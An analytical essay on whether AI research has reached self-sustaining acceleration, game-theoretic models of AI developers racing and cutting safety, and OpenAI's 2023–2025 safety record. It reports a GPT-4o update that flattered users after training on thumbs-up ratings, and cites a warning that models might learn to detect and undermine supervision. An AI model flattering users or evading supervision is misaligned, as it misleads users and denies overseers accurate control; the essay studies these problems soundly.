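The example assumes that *f* stays the same, and it ignores how long each round takes. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, drops both simplifications. He defines a "reproduction number" for AI research, similar to the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. Burtsev's number compares how strongly better AI raises research productivity with how quickly further progress becomes harder. Above 1, gains grow from one generation of models to the next, and below 1 they shrink.

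In Burtsev's model, fast progress does not prove that the number is above 1. A company can double its pace by hiring people and buying chips while the feedback remains weak. When the number has just passed 1, the loop grows so slowly at first that it looks like ordinary progress. The time between generations also limits how fast the loop can run. If the number is 2 and each generation takes six months, the gains from feedback can at most double every six months, however much money the company spends. If research keeps getting harder, the number can fall below 1 again and end the acceleration.

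Laboratories also learn from each other, so a laboratory that measured its own feedback loop perfectly could still be surprised by accelerating progress. Suppose each unit of progress at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 units of further progress there and 0.4 at the other. Each laboratory would measure its own loop at 0.7, well below the threshold of 1, but each unit of progress would lead to 1.1 units across the two laboratories, so their combined progress would accelerate.

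### Whether the loop has reached the threshold

People disagree about whether AI has started to improve itself partly because they define self-improvement differently. In a July note, METR (2026) points out that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for improvement without human help. Under the first definition, AI started improving itself some time ago.

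Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the phrase. They ask whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers, the computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing. In their model, this happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- the percentage by which algorithms eventually become more efficient for each 1% of extra research effort
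- the amount by which research effort grows when AI becomes more capable
- the amount by which AI becomes more capable when algorithms become more efficient

They estimate the first number at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the amount of research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. One point on the index is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. They estimate the third number at 6.5, so the product is greater than 1 if the second number is above about 0.15, which means that each extra point has to make research about 15% more productive.

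Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much each point has recently raised productivity. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown any gain from using AI for engineering. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points over that period, so the fourfold increase works out to about 9% per point, compounded. That is below the 15% threshold, so they conclude that the acceleration was probably not yet self-sustaining.

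The fourfold figure is a self-report of the kind METR found unreliable, and Cunningham and colleagues say it is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain was twofold, each point was worth only about 4%, and the loop is further from the threshold than the answers from Anthropic's staff suggest.

But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. If the first eight points together made research only 10% more productive, and the last eight accounted for the rest of the fourfold gain, then each of the last eight would have been worth more than 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the gain per point is rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

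Several bottlenecks could still stop this acceleration. New algorithms may need ever larger experiments to test them, or ever more computing power to be useful. AI might also become much better at tasks that are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, without improving at work that calls for judgement. Mathematics and software would then advance quickly while fields that rely more on judgement hardly changed.

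Chan and colleagues, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also think the threshold has not been reached but is probably near. They cite an earlier version of Cunningham's paper for this, so it is not independent confirmation. Their paper mainly describes what could follow. They calculate that once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single frontier developer's computing power could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers. If the returns to research effort then stayed at the levels estimated from past data and nothing else slowed progress, it would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

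These conditions are demanding, and the evidence on them is mixed. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a runaway acceleration looks impossible if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow that way. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and AI might help them do this better.

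### The case that AI is picking the easy fruit

Some AI researchers accept that AI now contributes to frontier research by itself, but think it finds only the easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, it will work fast at first and then stop, so its early pace will be a poor guide to how much of the tree it can pick.

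METR tested six AI models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% took them about 16 hours of work, much of it spent on ideas that failed. METR gave the models a late, highly optimized version of the program and let them spend up to $10,000. The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. The test was hard for the models because people had already found the easier improvements. But frontier laboratories have also been optimizing their methods for years, so the contest may resemble their situation quite closely.

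The technology writer Ramez Naam is also sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days. If spending on agents rises steeply while success at real research does not, much of that spending may be going to easy work.

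There is some evidence that AI is learning to judge which research is worth doing, a skill sceptics often say it lacks. When Anthropic compared its models with its researchers on decisions about what to do next, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models. Anthropic ran that comparison itself, and choosing the next step in a project is easier than thinking of a new one. METR's November assessment came after Naam's article but doesn't refute him, because AI could double the pace of well-specified tasks without making progress on the hard problems. The disagreement is about how much those hard problems matter for building the next model.

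People using AI have tended to overrate how much it already helps them, while forecasters have often underrated how well it would soon do on tests. So a laboratory that discounts its researchers' enthusiasm may be right about this year's speed-up and still fail to notice that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research is strengthening. That mistake would be dangerous, since Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI able to build its own successors could increase the risk that people lose control of AI.

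Outsiders can't settle the matter because the laboratories hold most of the data. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures for how much of the laboratories' research budgets goes on running AI agents. The best test would randomly give some research teams extra staff and others extra computing power, then measure how much more progress each made, but this would be expensive. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would help show how soon a shortage of computing power would limit the agents, though they would still be insiders' estimates.

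## Why competition can favour the least cautious developer

Each frontier laboratory relies on insiders' estimates like these when it decides whether to train or release a more capable model. Several laboratories face that decision at once, and if a model could cause a disaster for everybody, one laboratory going ahead is enough to create that risk. The danger may then depend more on what the least cautious developer does than on what the typical developer believes.

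There are two formal arguments for how the least cautious developer could end up in front. In the first, that developer gets ahead because it misjudges the danger. In the second, every developer knows exactly how great the danger is, but they all cut back on safety because they don't want a rival to win.

### One favourable error is enough

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which each member can take an action that would affect everyone. All the members want what is best for everyone. Each member estimates the value of the action and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The estimates contain random errors and are as likely to be too high as too low.

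Suppose building a certain AI system would do harm, with a true value of −1, and the errors in developers' estimates of that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A developer goes ahead by mistake only if its error is above +1, which happens 16% of the time, and holds back the other 84%. If five developers judge independently, the chance that they all hold back is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58%. With ten developers, it is 82%.

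The developer that goes ahead is not typical of the group. The highest of five such errors averages about 1.2, and the highest of ten about 1.5, even though the average error of all the developers is zero. Anyone who studied only the developer in front would find it far too optimistic and might wrongly conclude that the whole field was biased. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) points out that whoever wins an auction may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

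The curse also applies to actions that need everyone's agreement. Suppose a pause in AI development would do good, with a true value of +1, but works only if all five developers join. If each has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the pause harmful, there is a 58% chance that at least one refuses and the pause fails.

### Learning from other people's restraint

A developer is overconfident if it ignores what the others' restraint implies. Having the most favourable error is not itself overconfidence, because some developer has to have it. Suppose that projects' true values follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, so that good and bad projects are equally common, and that estimates are noisy enough to deserve only half weight. A developer whose own estimate is +0.3 should then expect a true value of +0.15. If it learns that four others made independent estimates and held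 back, it should expect a value of about −0.7.

Developers that cannot communicate can still allow for the curse by going ahead only if their estimate is well above zero. In the same set-up, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two developers should require an estimate above 0.54, and each of four an estimate above 1. If the true value is −1, this higher threshold cuts the chance that at least one of the four goes ahead from 50% to 9%. If the true value is +1, so the project is worth doing, the chance that at least one goes ahead is still 94%.

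If developers can communicate, voting works even better. If five developers agreed to follow the majority, the chance of the harmful project going ahead would fall from 58% to 3%. Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves as a group. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. They kept to the moratorium until a conference at Asilomar in 1975 produced guidelines.

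*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that people wrongly treat the curse as afflicting all agents, however well they reason. The figures above support this objection, but a developer can raise its bar by the right amount only if it realizes it is in such a situation and knows roughly how many others could act.

Another objection, raised in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, is that more conformity would not clearly have made the world better in past cases, as Bostrom and colleagues admit. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that earlier societies discouraged independent thought so strongly that a push in the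 other direction did some good. Another reason to discount the historical record when considering AI is that it can't include a mistake that nobody survived.

The assumption that errors are independent is more doubtful. AI developers read the same papers and use similar methods, so they probably share many mistakes. If half the variance in each developer's error came from a source shared by all five, the chance that at least one goes ahead would be about 41% instead of 58%. But shared errors also make the other developers' agreement less reassuring, because if the whole field overrates the same safeguard, a majority will vote to approve the harmful project.

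### Trading safety for speed

The unilateralist's curse concerns whether to act at all, but frontier laboratories have already decided to build advanced AI and now mostly choose how much care to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice in a race to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, which is its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

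A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity, or how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by an amount *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower has two options:

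- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower values that success at 1 − *e*, so it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*.
- It can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It then wins, succeeds with a probability of almost *s* − *d*, and can expect that amount.

Overtaking pays if *s* − *d* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The safest level that the leader can choose without tempting the follower to overtake is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, or 1 if the result is greater than 1. This matches the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give. It produces these safety levels for the leader:

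| Leader's lead | Enmity 0.1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so the race ends in disaster 80% of the time. Both teams judge the risk correctly, and both would be better off if they took full precautions. The leader's expected value would rise from 0.2 to 1, and the follower's from 0.1 to 0.5. But if the leader did take full precautions, the follower could cut its safety to just under 0.9, win the race and raise its expected value to about 0.9. The leader cuts its own safety first because it knows this.

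With the same lead and an enmity of 0.1, the leader can choose complete safety. The follower would still have to give up 0.1 of safety to win, but it now values winning only slightly more than a rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust between teams, sharing technology and merging projects.

Such agreements are easier to reach early. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the same model, notes that before anyone knows which firm is most capable, each has an equal chance of winning. At that stage each firm's expected payoff rises with the expected level of safety, so all would gain from a binding promise to be careful. Once a firm knows that it is slightly behind, it has a reason to break the promise.

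### Racing at an expected loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which rivals race even though they expect to lose by it. A country that expects a payoff of −1 from racing and −3 from letting its rival win will race, even though it would prefer that nobody did. The paper uses this to explain why the United States and China are speeding up dangerous research when theory suggests that they should wait. But their behaviour is just as easy to explain if both governments underestimate the risk and expect to gain.

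*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. In this model, countries cut safety to the lowest workable level. That result follows almost directly from the assumptions, because each country's payoff is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, with no term for disaster. Safety slows capability and adds nothing to the payoff, so a rational country chooses as little of it as it can. The argument shows what would happen if governments ignored the risk completely, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* the teams do count the risk and cut safety anyway.

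### What rivals know about each other

One might expect better information to make a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues found that it often does the opposite. Their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster for teams with an enmity of 1 whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
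| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is just behind can see that a small cut in safety would win the race, while a team with no information can't tell whether a cut would change the result. But the effect of information depends on enmity. In a model where enmity is 0.5 and capabilities lie between 0 and 0.5, two teams face a 78% chance of disaster if each knows only its own capability, and 67% if each also knows the other's. Merging projects helps because having fewer teams usually reduces the danger.

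In this model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They call a race "decisive" if a small advantage in performance makes a large difference to the chance of winning. A team that is 0.1 ahead wins 62% of the time at a decisiveness of 5, and 99% at a decisiveness of 50. As decisiveness grows without limit, their model produces the same rule for the leader's safety as *Racing to the Precipice*.

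When luck matters more, cutting corners does less to improve a team's chance of winning, so teams are more careful. Public information is then safer than private information, because weak teams learn that they have little chance and stop taking risks. In very decisive races with high enmity, public information is more dangerous, because teams that are nearly level learn how close they are and cut their precautions.

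Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rapidly built more missiles. By 1961, when the Americans learned of their mistake, they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. A country can therefore race hard because it has misjudged its rival, but this example does not test the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one example for each combination of public or private information and a large or small gap, and others might fit less well.

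They also suggest that people who expect rapid and certain progress will probably treat a race as more decisive, so unfounded hype could make them take more risks. Short timelines can therefore weaken safety even if nobody underestimates the difficulty of alignment. A laboratory that thinks the winner will emerge within a year has more reason to skip a three-month test than one that expects a long contest with many changes of leader.

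### Laggards and safer technology

*Racing to the Precipice* finds that a close race is the most dangerous kind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that this depends on how hostile the rivals are and how far behind one of them is. In its model, two countries can use a new technology immediately or wait until they understand its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the country behind is very weak, that country waits unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the country behind is not far behind, it gambles on an unsafe version, and the danger falls if it catches up. *The IAEA Solution* studies a pact that might stop such gambles, in which the country behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

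Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer may not reduce the overall danger, and can even increase it. Suppose two rivals refuse to use their most powerful system while it has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and use a weaker one with a 5% chance instead. If safety researchers reduce the powerful system's risk to 15%, the rivals may decide to use it, tripling their risk of disaster from 5% to 15%. A large enough improvement would still make everybody safer.

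### Reasons to hold back

Developers watch each other and can adjust their safety levels over time, rather than choosing them once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each speed up, slow down or pause at any time. In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

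If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing cannot last, because even without a law or any concern for the public, each firm would rather pause than keep risking its own future profits. At intermediate levels, the firms may either race or slow down, because each will do what it expects the other to do.

Firms that underestimate the danger can start a race that competition alone would not have caused. Suppose two firms' profits grow by 20% a year if both race and by 10% if both keep pace with safety research, but racing also brings a constant risk of disaster. Both firms are better off at the slower pace if that risk is more than 10% a year, which is the growth they give up by slowing down. If the true risk is 15% a year but the firms believe it is 5%, they will prefer to race even if each trusts the other to slow down.

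The firms must also be able to see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest systems until release, because a firm that breaks an informal truce can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Frontier laboratories use models internally before releasing them. In September 2026 the leaders of several laboratories supported Dario Amodei's call to slow frontier development, but publicly supporting a slowdown is far easier than pausing, and rivals cannot readily check whether a laboratory has paused.

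Reputation can also give developers a reason to be careful. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a chance that the public finds out about a team's unsafe methods and refuses to use its product. Suppose two careful teams would each get half of the market, but a careless team would work three times as fast as a careful rival and get 75% if nobody found out. Carelessness then increases a team's market share on average only if the chance of exposure is below one in three. Legal liability can also discourage carelessness, since a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has less to gain from speed. Both protect better against small accidents than against catastrophes, because a company cannot pay for damage that destroys it, and exposure after a disaster comes too late to prevent it.

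In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people respond to rivals. They paired participants, who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but they raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

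Neither raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% nor people's general attitude to risk made a significant difference to how often they chose the unsafe option. The most reliable predictor was the rival's previous move, with people more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, was less certain. When both players had just chosen the safe option, a player who was further ahead was less likely to make an unsafe choice, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses.

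The analysis covered 338 participants, but Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed, so another experiment should test them. In the game, a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, while an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Still, the results suggest that caution, like recklessness, can spread, because players tended to switch to safe development after a rival played safe.

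### Telling misjudgement from competition

A laboratory that shortens its safety tests, as OpenAI did, or drops a promise to pause, as Anthropic did, may have misjudged the danger, or it may be cutting safety to stay ahead of its rivals. Better evidence should make a developer more careful if it has misjudged the danger. A developer that is cutting safety to stay ahead should become more careful when its rivals slow down, even without new evidence about the danger.

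Competition and a mistake about a rival can also act together. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader with an enmity of 0.5 that thinks its lead is 0.05 when it is really 0.1 will choose a safety level of 0.1 instead of 0.2. Competition explains why it cuts safety at all, and the mistake explains why it cuts safety further. Bostrom and colleagues give the historical example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realized in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and at first vowed to tell nobody. After war broke out, he told his colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

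*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in an AI race might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. It adds that even people trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. If a laboratory went ahead with a dangerous project, the internal risk estimates it wrote before deciding would help to show whether competition or misjudgement was the cause. If it had privately put the risk at 20%, competition is the likelier explanation. If it had put the risk at 1% when the evidence pointed to 20%, misjudgement is more likely. But people who badly want to stay in a race may persuade themselves that the risk is low, in which case competition would have caused the mistaken estimate.

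## OpenAI, 2023 to 2025: a four-year alignment plan and shorter safety tests

Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI announced that it would try to solve alignment in four years, closed the team leading that work, shortened its safety tests and withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered users. Several former employees blamed a preference for products over safety. OpenAI's accounts and press reports suggest several causes, only some of which involve overconfidence.

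### A plan to automate alignment research

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, announced a new "Superalignment" team to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), such systems could arrive within the decade, and the company had no way to control them. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years.

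The difficulty was supervising systems much smarter than people. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT partly by having people rate its answers and adjusting the model to produce more of what the raters liked. This method works only if the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, and Leike and Sutskever expected that people would be unable to judge the work of such systems.

They therefore planned to build an AI system that was about as good at alignment research as a person, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to help align more capable systems step by step. Building the first automated researcher involved three tasks:

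- Training it on work that people find hard to judge. Other AI systems would help with the judging, and the team would study how a model applies what it learned under supervision to tasks that nobody can supervise.
- Checking the trained model, with automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the network.
- Testing the checks themselves, by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks caught them.

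The plan is attractive because people would have to align only a system of roughly human ability, whose work they could still mostly follow. But they would have to trust that system's research in a field where they don't know the answers themselves. Errors could also build up if each generation of AI helped align the next. If each handover had a 95% chance of success, the chance of ten successes in a row would be only about 60%.

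Leike and Sutskever acknowledged some of these dangers, warning in a footnote that future models might learn to detect and undermine supervision during training. They called the goal incredibly ambitious and did not guarantee success. Their standard for "solving" the problem was also demanding, because it included convincing other experts that they had solved it.

OpenAI gave no probability that its four-year alignment plan would succeed, so its forecast is hard to score. But the company was optimistic on thin evidence, citing promising preliminary experiments, better measures of progress and the chance to study many of the problems on existing models. It also said it needed scientific breakthroughs, which are much harder to schedule than engineering.

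Some critics objected to the whole approach, including the technology entrepreneur Liron Shapira, who called that July for the company to stop in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*. In its announcement, OpenAI did not specify when it would hold back more capable models if alignment research fell behind. Leike and Sutskever hoped that if the team failed to reach high confidence in its solutions, its findings would still help OpenAI and others plan.

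Outside forecasters were doubtful too. In May 2024, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave OpenAI a 3% chance of announcing success by the end of June 2027, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI: Exodus*. Their estimate had been only 5% at the start of the week in which Sutskever and Leike left the company.

### What happened to the computing power

OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported that Leike had called this "not a small amount". But the promise was based on what the company had in July 2023, so the amount would not grow with the company. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power that month and doubled its total every year, it would have 1,600 units by July 2027, and the promised 20 would be just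 over 1% of the total.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team got much less than 20%, according to six people familiar with its work. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and managers routinely refused the team's requests for more in between. One of the six said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and nearly everything in the last year. The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

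Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. That August, after five senators wrote to ask about its safety practices, the company said it would continue to uphold the promise (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the promise as at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV.

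Altman's version of the promise is broader than the original. In the announcement, OpenAI had promised the computing power for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and said the team's work would add to existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. If OpenAI could count that existing work, it could keep its promise while giving the new research very little computing power. But OpenAI also said in the announcement that many teams would contribute, so it did not promise the whole 20% to the Superalignment team, although Kahn's report suggests that it did.

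### The end of the team and Leike's reasons for leaving

In November 2023, Sutskever and other members of OpenAI's board voted to fire Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Kahn's sources said he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to get it computing power. Five of them said the shortage got worse after the board dispute, but another said it had existed from the beginning, in which case the dispute can explain only part of it.

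OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. The company then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for some time and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024), and he wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into preparing for its next models, including work on security, monitoring and alignment.

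Within days of Leike's criticism, Sutskever, who had led the same team with him, wrote in his farewell that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Sutskever's praise is weaker evidence than Leike's criticism, because departing employees had risked losing their shares if they didn't sign agreements not to criticize OpenAI. Altman said he had not known about that provision and promised to fix it.

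Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They stressed close testing of the models OpenAI was building and wrote that it was fine if meeting the company's safety standard delayed releases.

Mowshowitz quotes a commentator who thought OpenAI could not afford basic research on distant dangers. Mowshowitz found this implausible because the company could raise money so easily, and he blamed a clash of cultures or a political fight instead. His explanation fits the refused requests better, although even a rich company can run short of chips when its product teams also want them.

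OpenAI largely withheld the resources the plan depended on. The team's end after ten months shows that the company put other work first, as one would expect under competitive pressure. It doesn't show that four years was too short, though it may well have been. Leike did not claim that alignment had turned out to be harder than he had expected. The reasons managers refused his requests have not become public. They may have thought the danger remote, or thought it serious and still given the chips to products.

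OpenAI also lost much of its safety expertise. Mowshowitz lists seven safety researchers who had left in the preceding six months, two of whom OpenAI had fired for allegedly leaking information. A former researcher told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that nearly half of the staff who had worked on AGI safety were gone by August 2024.

### A launch date set before the tests

OpenAI launched a new model, GPT-4o, the week Leike resigned. It was the company's first big chance to apply its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that testers had squeezed the evaluations for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a deadline set by the company's leaders. Three people familiar with the events said that some safety staff had felt pressured to hurry, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees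 to a launch party before testing began.

A member of the team that ran the tests agreed that the timing had been squeezed, but told the newspaper that a week was enough to finish them. The team had rehearsed for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and promised more time in future.

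The deadline is the clearest cause here. Employees who complained about the rush still expected the model to pass, so they weren't accusing the company's leaders of misjudging how dangerous it was. The fallback was a real safeguard, but it also protected the launch date, because if the model had failed, OpenAI would have released a different version on the same date. The fallback could help only if testers could find the problem within a week. OpenAI had also warned its safety advisers that they would have little time to study the results.

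### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Eight people familiar with the tests told the newspaper that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and that one tester called the change "reckless".

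The cut in testing time looks steepest when compared with GPT-4. GPT-4 was a large advance that OpenAI's testers had little experience with, while later models resembled it and testers knew better what to look for. OpenAI had also already shortened testing in 2024, when it gave GPT-4o only a week. But if the Financial Times' sources were right, OpenAI did not give all of its later tests the extra time it had promised after that launch.

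OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. This is plausible for tests with fixed questions, since a program can run thousands of them overnight and score the answers. It is less convincing for finding dangers that nobody has thought of. Windows Central reports that testers of GPT-4 discovered some dangerous capabilities only two months into their work. They could then write automatic tests for those capabilities, but the next model might have different ones.

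Automation would have to make testers 26 times as productive for one week of testing to be as good as six months. If testers had a 10% chance of finding a particular hidden flaw in each week of work, they would have a 94% chance of finding it in 26 weeks. If automation made them five times as productive, their chance of finding it in one week would rise from 10% to 41%.

The Financial Times also reported cuts in what the testers examined. Testers can assess how dangerous a model could be if misused by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on specialized material, for instance about viruses. This requires specially made data and outside experts. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had done such tests only on older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report for the newer o3-mini mentioned that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result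 for o3-mini itself. This gap was more serious than the short timetable, because running the remaining tests faster could not fill it.

A former technical employee also criticized OpenAI for testing "checkpoints", versions of a model that developers were still changing, instead of the released version. OpenAI said the two were almost identical. But even a small change in training can have a large effect on behaviour, as OpenAI found two weeks after the Financial Times report.

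### The update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model too agreeable, a fault known as sycophancy. The model praised people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company approved the update.

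OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Changes that look harmless individually can do this together. As an invented example, suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 4 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 1.5 points towards flattery. One change leaves the candid answer 2.5 points ahead, but all three put the flattering answer half a point ahead, so training makes flattery more common.

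OpenAI reviewed the combined update in several ways:

- Automated tests of such things as mathematics, coding and personality generally gave good results.
- Safety tests checked mainly for harm that a malicious user could cause with the model's help.
- In an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.
- Experienced staff talked to the model at length, and some of them said that its behaviour felt slightly off.

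None of these staff specifically reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no pre-launch test for it. Its managers had to choose, and they relied on favourable measurements over the staff's vague unease.

By Sunday 27 April, the update was clearly behaving badly. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

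The decision was less careless than it looks in hindsight. If expert testers feel uneasy about most updates and most of those turn out fine, their unease is weak evidence, though OpenAI did not say how often this happened. The favourable A/B test was also weak evidence, because flattery makes users like a model more. The technology writer Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the A/B test over its staff's judgement.

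Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* concludes that OpenAI released the update prematurely. This is true in that OpenAI should have written a test for sycophancy first. More time with its existing tests would probably have made little difference, because users would have kept giving a flattering model thumbs-up ratings. The main cause of the failure was a test that measured the wrong thing. OpenAI also trusted its tests too much, which is overconfidence about a safeguard, but one case cannot show that the company does this habitually.

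The failure partly resembled the problem the Superalignment team had set out to solve. Leike and Sutskever had worried that people would be unable to judge systems much smarter than themselves. This system was not superintelligent, yet its raters still rewarded behaviour that its developers did not want.
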